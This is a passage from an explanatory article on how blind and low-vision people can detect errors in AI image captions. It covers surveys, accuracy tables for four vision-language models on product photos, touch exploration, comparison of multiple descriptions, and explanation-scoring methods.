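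When captions didn't fit their tweets, stressing that the caption might be wrong lowered average trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale. People also rated these captions as less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 instead of 3.8 out of 5). Trust in captions that did fit stayed the same. Expressing the uncertainty in numbers worked about as well as expressing it in words. The effects were small, and the experiment measured trust but didn't test whether people could tell which captions were wrong.

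Careful wording also can't correct a bad confidence estimate. The software captioned a photo of an alligator on a golf course as a horse, with 98% confidence, so one group of participants heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this" before the wrong caption. The tweet mentioned an alligator, which gave readers a clue to the error, but they would have no such clue if "a man eating with a fork" were the wrong caption beside a message about lunch.

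### How often product descriptions are wrong

Blind and low-vision people use VLMs to identify food, clothing and medicine. For *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI captioning tools. About three quarters used AI to identify products at least once a week, and more than 45% relied mostly or almost always on AI to read medicine labels. More than half rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person.

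The error respondents reported most often was a correct caption that left out something important, such as the brand or the ingredients. Errors in partly correct captions can be more dangerous because they are harder to notice. One respondent's tool identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. The reverse mistake could have sent him to hospital.

Garg and colleagues then tested four VLMs from 2024 and 2025 on 1,859 photographs of products taken by blind people. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, and the researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand. These are the percentages of correct captions:

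| Problem with the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Any problem | 1,130 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6 | 76.4 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |
| Blur, bad framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 27.3 | 15.9 |

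The best model made mistakes on 1.5% of the good photographs and 25% of the poor ones. Tests on clear, well-framed pictures are therefore a weak measure of how reliable a model is for someone who can't see what the camera is pointing at.

Some of these failures were omissions, because a caption that named the right product but missed its flavour counted as wrong. On the other hand, the researchers left out photographs that most sighted people couldn't describe or that the researchers themselves couldn't identify, and everyday use includes such photographs.

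### Exploring the image by touch

One substitute for a heatmap is ImageExplorer, which Lee, Herskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2022. It lets people move a finger over an image and hear what is at each point. According to the University of Michigan, the first layer contains the image's main elements, and users can open a second layer for the details of an element. Sounds guide the finger, and the app tracks progress so that users don't miss anything. According to the App Store's *Image-Explorer* listing, users also get a text summary with a caption, tags and a list of objects.

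If the caption mentions a man eating with a fork, a user exploring the image by touch might find the labels "person", "plate" and "bread" but no "fork", which is a reason to doubt that word. A touch version of a heatmap would be less useful because it gives locations without labels. It could lead a blind user's finger to the man's hand, but they still wouldn't know that the hand holds bread.

Those labels come from software that also makes mistakes. An object detector may miss a real fork that is half under a napkin, and the user would then reject a correct word. It may also label the bread as a fork, which would seem to confirm the error. The check is more useful if the detector and the captioning model tend to make different mistakes.

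The University of Michigan presents ImageExplorer as a way to encourage scepticism and verify captions independently, but its page is promotional and gives no measurements. The researchers later released the app publicly and logged its use. *ImageExplorer Deployment* (2024) reports that 371 users uploaded 651 images and explored images 694 times in 12 months. This averages fewer than two explorations per person, although a few people may have used the app much more than the rest. The logs record which features people used in ordinary life, but they can't show whether touching the image helped anyone notice a false caption.

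Effort may be one reason for the low use. *ImageExplorer Deployment* notes that touch interfaces give rich spatial detail but may take longer and require more concentration than text. *ImageAssist* (Nair, Zhu and Smith, 2023) tried to make touch exploration easier by adding tools, including a menu of the areas in an image and a beacon that guides the user to the area they choose. A menu like this could let a user check for a fork much faster than by searching the whole picture with a finger.

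### Comparing several descriptions

Some blind users already check a description by running the same photograph through several apps. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a system that automates this. It asks GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to describe the image three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro then splits the nine descriptions into separate facts, groups those about the same thing, and writes one description that includes the disagreements.

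For example, a coffee table's top might be marble in five of nine descriptions, glass in three and wood in one. The merged description would mention a table with a "marble or glass or wood top", and users can choose to hear how many descriptions support each version. The system also writes a short summary of where the models' descriptions agree, where they differ and which details came from only one model. This helps users identify which claims may be wrong, which a single confidence figure for a whole caption does not.

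Fifteen blind and low-vision people tested the system on nine difficult images, such as blurry photographs, maps and a chart. For three of the images they had a single description, for three they had a list of all nine, and for three they had the merged description with the summary. They had up to four minutes per image to name any claims that seemed unreliable. The researchers then compared the claims with the images:

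| Claims that participants named | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative (the image can't settle them) | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Neither incorrect nor speculative | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions and irrelevant comments | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged version as with a single description. False alarms fell from 21% of the total to 11%, so participants weren't just doubting everything. But the table gives only the number of errors they caught. Since nine descriptions contain more errors than one, the share they caught may have risen much less than 4.9 times.

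The participants' reasons are clearer evidence that comparing descriptions helped. When they had only one description, they mostly objected to a lack of detail. They also paid attention to tone, and one participant considered the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps". The researchers found that the chart was among the images whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When participants had several descriptions, about 95% of their objections were based on disagreements between the descriptions.

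Average reliability ratings fell from 5.78 out of 7 for a single description to 3.93 for the merged version. Lower trust was probably appropriate for these images, which the researchers had chosen because models struggle with them, but it might not be for easy images. Disagreement between models can also make users doubt true statements. One participant rejected a correct mention of Romania on a map because only some of the models had included it.

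The opposite problem is more serious, because comparing descriptions doesn't reveal a mistake that all the models make. Garg and colleagues showed their four models a badly framed photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero. Gemini, Llama and Molmo identified it as Pepsi Zero, and GPT as Dr Pepper Zero. A user who trusted the majority, or the model with the best overall record, would have been wrong.

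If GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made errors independently, both would fail on about 7% of the poor photographs (0.251 × 0.283). The real share is probably higher, since blur or a missing part of the label makes the task harder for both. Repeated answers from one model are probably even more likely to be wrong together, although Mann and colleagues found that agreement among ten answers from one model predicts correctness fairly well.

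### Scoring the explanation

A third approach is to have the model explain its answer and then give the user a score for the explanation. An explanation without a score can do harm. Kayser and colleagues found that doctors were less likely to notice wrong suggestions when they were given written explanations than when they were given heatmaps. *Believing without Seeing* proposes two scores for visual question answering, and a screen reader can read both aloud.

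The first, visual fidelity, measures whether the details in the explanation match the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into $K$ yes-or-no questions, each about one visible detail, and then answers them by looking at the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers:

$$S_{\text{VF}} = \frac{\text{number of "yes" answers}}{K}$$

The second, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. The method hides every mention of the possible answers in the explanation. A separate language model then estimates the probability $p_j$ that the remaining text implies each possible answer $j$. With $p_0$ for the answer the VLM chose, the score is

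$$S_{\text{C}} = \frac{p_0}{\sum_j p_j}$$

In one example, a VLM asked to choose the time of day in a photograph answered "noon" when the correct answer was "afternoon". Its explanation mentioned shadows and a clock, but not the time on the clock. The explanation implied "noon" with probability 0.98 and "afternoon" with 0.72, with almost nothing for the other options, so contrastiveness was about 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. Visual fidelity was 0.50 because the description of the shadows was wrong. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of about 0.29, a clear sign that the answer may be wrong.

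The researchers tested the scores on people who could not see the images. Each person read ten questions with the VLM's answer and explanation, and judged whether the answer was right or wrong, or chose "unsure". Half of the answers were wrong. Each row below is based on 300 judgements about A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require common sense or outside knowledge. Accuracy leaves out the "unsure" responses:

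| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity score | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness score | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| The two scores multiplied | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Details that passed or failed the check | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |

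The combined score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 15.4 points. But a random number also lowered it by 10 points, so much of the drop may come from seeing any score. The random number also made people reject more correct answers, while the combined score made them reject fewer, which is good evidence that the combined score carried useful information.

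The last row may suit blind users best. In this format, people read up to two details that GPT-4o had confirmed and up to two that it had not, instead of a number. A user who hears that the fork failed the check knows to doubt that detail. The format also raised accuracy from 59.4% to 69.1% on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

None of this shows how well the scores work for blind people. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and required a university degree, US residence and English as a first language. They did not select for blindness or low vision or report participants' vision, so most participants were probably sighted people without access to the image. The researchers leave testing with blind and low-vision people to future work.

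The results could differ in either direction for blind users. Blind users may know the typical mistakes of their tools, and they often know where a photograph came from or are holding the object in it. But Chen, Iyer and Pavel cite earlier work in which blind users found VLM answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did. Listening to an explanation and its score through a screen reader also takes more effort than glancing at them.

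The scores are harder to apply to a free-form description. Contrastiveness needs a list of possible answers, which a description doesn't provide. VizWiz questions have no fixed options either, so GPT-4o was given the correct answer and generated three wrong alternatives. A user who wants to know whether "fork" is right has no correct answer to supply. A system could suggest "spoon" and "bread" as alternatives, but the score would then depend on how good the suggestions were.

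Visual fidelity transfers more easily because a description is already a list of visible details, but it only checks details the text mentions. A description of a food packet can score a perfect 1 while leaving out the allergy warning. Missing information was the most common complaint in Garg and colleagues' survey. Comparing several descriptions can help, since one may mention the warning.

The checking model can also be wrong. Experts judged 95.0% of GPT-4o's answers to the verification questions to be correct. At that rate, if errors are independent, checking five details has about a 23% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. The errors may not be fully random, because a model may repeat the mistake it made when it wrote the description.

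For GPT-4o's answers on VizWiz, the combined score was slightly higher on average for wrong answers than for correct ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the answer key. For example, "downtown Toronto" counted as wrong because the key listed answers such as "tall buildings". They examined 20 supposedly wrong answers with a visual fidelity above 0.9 and found that 12 were valid and eight were real errors.

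### Evidence from outside the model

Blind people also check descriptions without relying on another model's reading of the same photograph, for example by touch. One of Chen, Iyer and Pavel's participants pointed out that when models disagree about whether a medicine bottle is square or round, the person holding it can feel its shape. Touch is less useful for telling pears from peaches in identical cans. In an earlier study that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants caught only about half of an object recogniser's errors on common foods, perhaps because many of the packages had similar shapes and sizes.

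Taking another photograph can help because it gives the model new information. All four models that Garg and colleagues tested failed to identify a box of the cold medicine Mucinex when a blurry, rotated photograph cut off half of the "M". Three of the four succeeded with a second photograph that was still blurry and rotated but showed the whole "M". But users need to know what to change, and only six of the 86 people surveyed were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photograph wasn't good enough.

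A sighted person can check the description against the image, and 53.5% of the respondents relied mostly or almost always on human help when safety mattered most. When privacy mattered most, 55.8% relied mostly or almost always on AI alone, often because they would be embarrassed to discuss the subject with another person. Someone who wants to identify a medicine they would rather keep private may have both concerns.
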